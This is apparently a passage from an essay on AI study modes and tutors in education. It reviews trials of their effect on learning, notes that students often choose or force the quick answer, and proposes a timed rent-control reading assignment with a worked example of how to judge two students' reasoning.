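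Evidence about study modes is thin. *TeachLM* (2025) reports dozens of trial conversations with the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic versions, in which the chatbots gave away answers, relied on multiple-choice questions and often missed what the student was trying to learn. This was an informal test of 2025 models by researchers presenting their own educational model. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet systematically evaluated study modes in live classrooms.

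OpenAI has since run a randomised trial with more than 300 college students. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than those using ordinary online resources without AI, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. The trial found no such gain in neuroscience, according to Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*. Because the comparison group had no AI, the trial doesn't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT.

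Research on AI tutors in general is growing quickly. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) drew on 20 studies that could show cause and effect, and judged that tools with teaching guardrails, such as giving steps instead of answers, looked more promising than general chatbots. By November, Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 such studies, but it warns against applying the findings broadly to American schools.

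Calling a chatbot a tutor does not ensure that it helps students learn. In one of the largest trials, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. In classes with access to the tutor, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in other classes on the same course, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The tutor may have drawn students away from activities that would have taught them more. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this trial with another in which a little AI maths practice seemed to help struggling middle school pupils. Both trials concern how well students learned a subject, which is quite different from how well they judge an argument.

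### Students prefer the tool that asks least of them

Students often prefer the less demanding tool even when they learn less from it. Chen and colleagues' participants preferred the structured notes, which led to their lowest scores. In Joshi and Vogel's third experiment, readers ranked writing notes without AI last of the six options. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) found that high school students processed material more actively when the AI tutored them than when it solved the problem, but also showed more signs of stress.

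Students can also get round a tool that tries to make them think. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that 49% ignored the tool's guidance, 21% reworded their requests to avoid it and 18% asked outright for the answer. Restrictions may still make some difference, since answer-seeking was 92% on an unrestricted platform and 67% on restricted ones. However, different students used the platforms for different courses or purposes, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gap.

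Students don't seem to take the quick answer mainly out of ignorance. When Contractor and Reyes asked the Middlebury students how AI affects learning, most named both a benefit and a harm, and said the effect depended on how people used it. But a student with three readings due tomorrow has a good reason to want the quick answer, and can usually leave study mode at any time.

However, people don't always choose the easiest option. In Joshi and Vogel's second experiment, 77% of readers preferred choosing the passages themselves, even though it took longer. In the third, readers' favourite was an AI summary with blanks to fill in. People may accept a small amount of effort with an obvious purpose, even if they won't accept a full page of justification.

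Teachers can also change what the assignment rewards. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) reports on a University of Southern California study, which found that most students used AI as a shortcut unless their professors steered them towards more thoughtful use. If teachers mark a student's record of his reasoning instead of a polished essay, a finished answer from a chatbot saves him less work. Teachers would have to use this sparingly, perhaps for one important reading a month, or students would start filling in the record by rote, writing "worth adding" in every box.

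### An assignment on the rent control passage

The following assignment combines several of these steps. It uses the one-paragraph rent control reading from the earlier comparison of summaries, together with the slanted summary that keeps only the landlords' response and the economists' disagreement. Nobody has tested the assignment as a whole. Its first five steps take about 45 minutes.

| Step | What the student does | What the student records |
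|---|---|---|
| 1. Before reading (3 minutes) | Considers whether the city should cap rents | A rating from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), or "undecided", with one reason |
| 2. Reading alone (12 minutes) | Reads the passage on paper | One sentence on what it is about, a new rating, the best reason on each side, and something that would change his mind |
| 3. Comparing (10 minutes) | Checks the AI summary against the passage | What the summary left out, moved or reworded |
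| 4. Arguing back (10 minutes) | Challenges the summary's emphasis | Three or four sentences making the strongest case it neglects, with a quotation from the passage |
| 5. Deciding again (10 minutes) | Reconsiders his view | A final rating, a new sentence on what the passage is about, the cause of any change, and a reply to the other side |
| 6. A week later (5 minutes) | Considers a new case without notes or AI, such as capping rents for small shops | A view, a reason and what an opponent would say |

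The first two steps should happen in class, without devices. Tao and colleagues set no rules about AI while their students drafted their proposals, and 46% of the students said they had used it, though most of them used it only to improve the writing. Teachers can't rely on software to check afterwards whether students used AI. Adewumi and colleagues ran their students' work through two AI detectors, whose estimates for the same essay differed by 26 percentage points on average.

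Taking a rating at each stage separates the effect of the passage from that of the summary. A student who moves from 6 to 4 at step 2 has responded to the passage. If he moves only at step 5, the cause may be the summary or the ten minutes he spent arguing against it, and the teacher has to look at his reasons to tell which.

Suppose Tom and Nora both rate caps at 5 after reading the passage and 3 at the end. Tom explains, "Caps reduce the number of homes, so they don't work." At step 2 he wrote that the passage was about who gets to live in a city, but now he writes that it is about housing supply. He doesn't mention existing tenants, and he treats something that may have happened in a few cities as a general rule. When the teacher asks what a supporter of caps would say, he replies that supporters don't understand economics. He has probably adopted the summary's frame.

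Nora writes, "Tenants who stay put gain a lot, but people who want to move here have no vote, and even a small fall in the number of homes hurts them. I'd go back to 5 if a city like ours had capped rents and landlords hadn't sold." She uses a point the summary left out, answers the strongest opposing argument and names evidence that would change her mind. Her change looks considered, even though her final rating is the same as Tom's.

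The teacher shouldn't mark a student down just because his reason also appears in the summary, since a borrowed reason can be a good one. An unchanged rating also doesn't show that a student resisted the AI's framing. He might stay at 5 and still come to see the passage as a dispute about supply, which is why he describes the passage twice. A short conversation also helps, because some students think carefully but write little, and others write fluent justifications for a view they took from the AI.

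For a whole class, the teacher can prepare a second summary that keeps only the tenants' gains and give each student one of the two at random. If ratings rise among students who read about tenants and fall among those who read about landlords, the summaries are probably influencing them, whatever reasons they give. With 30 students, comparing final ratings would reliably detect only a gap of at least about one standard deviation, roughly twice the gap between opposite summaries in the search experiment. To detect a gap as small as the one in that experiment, she would need about 130 students, though comparing each student's change since step 2 could reduce the number. Afterwards, she should show everyone both summaries and let them revise their ratings again.
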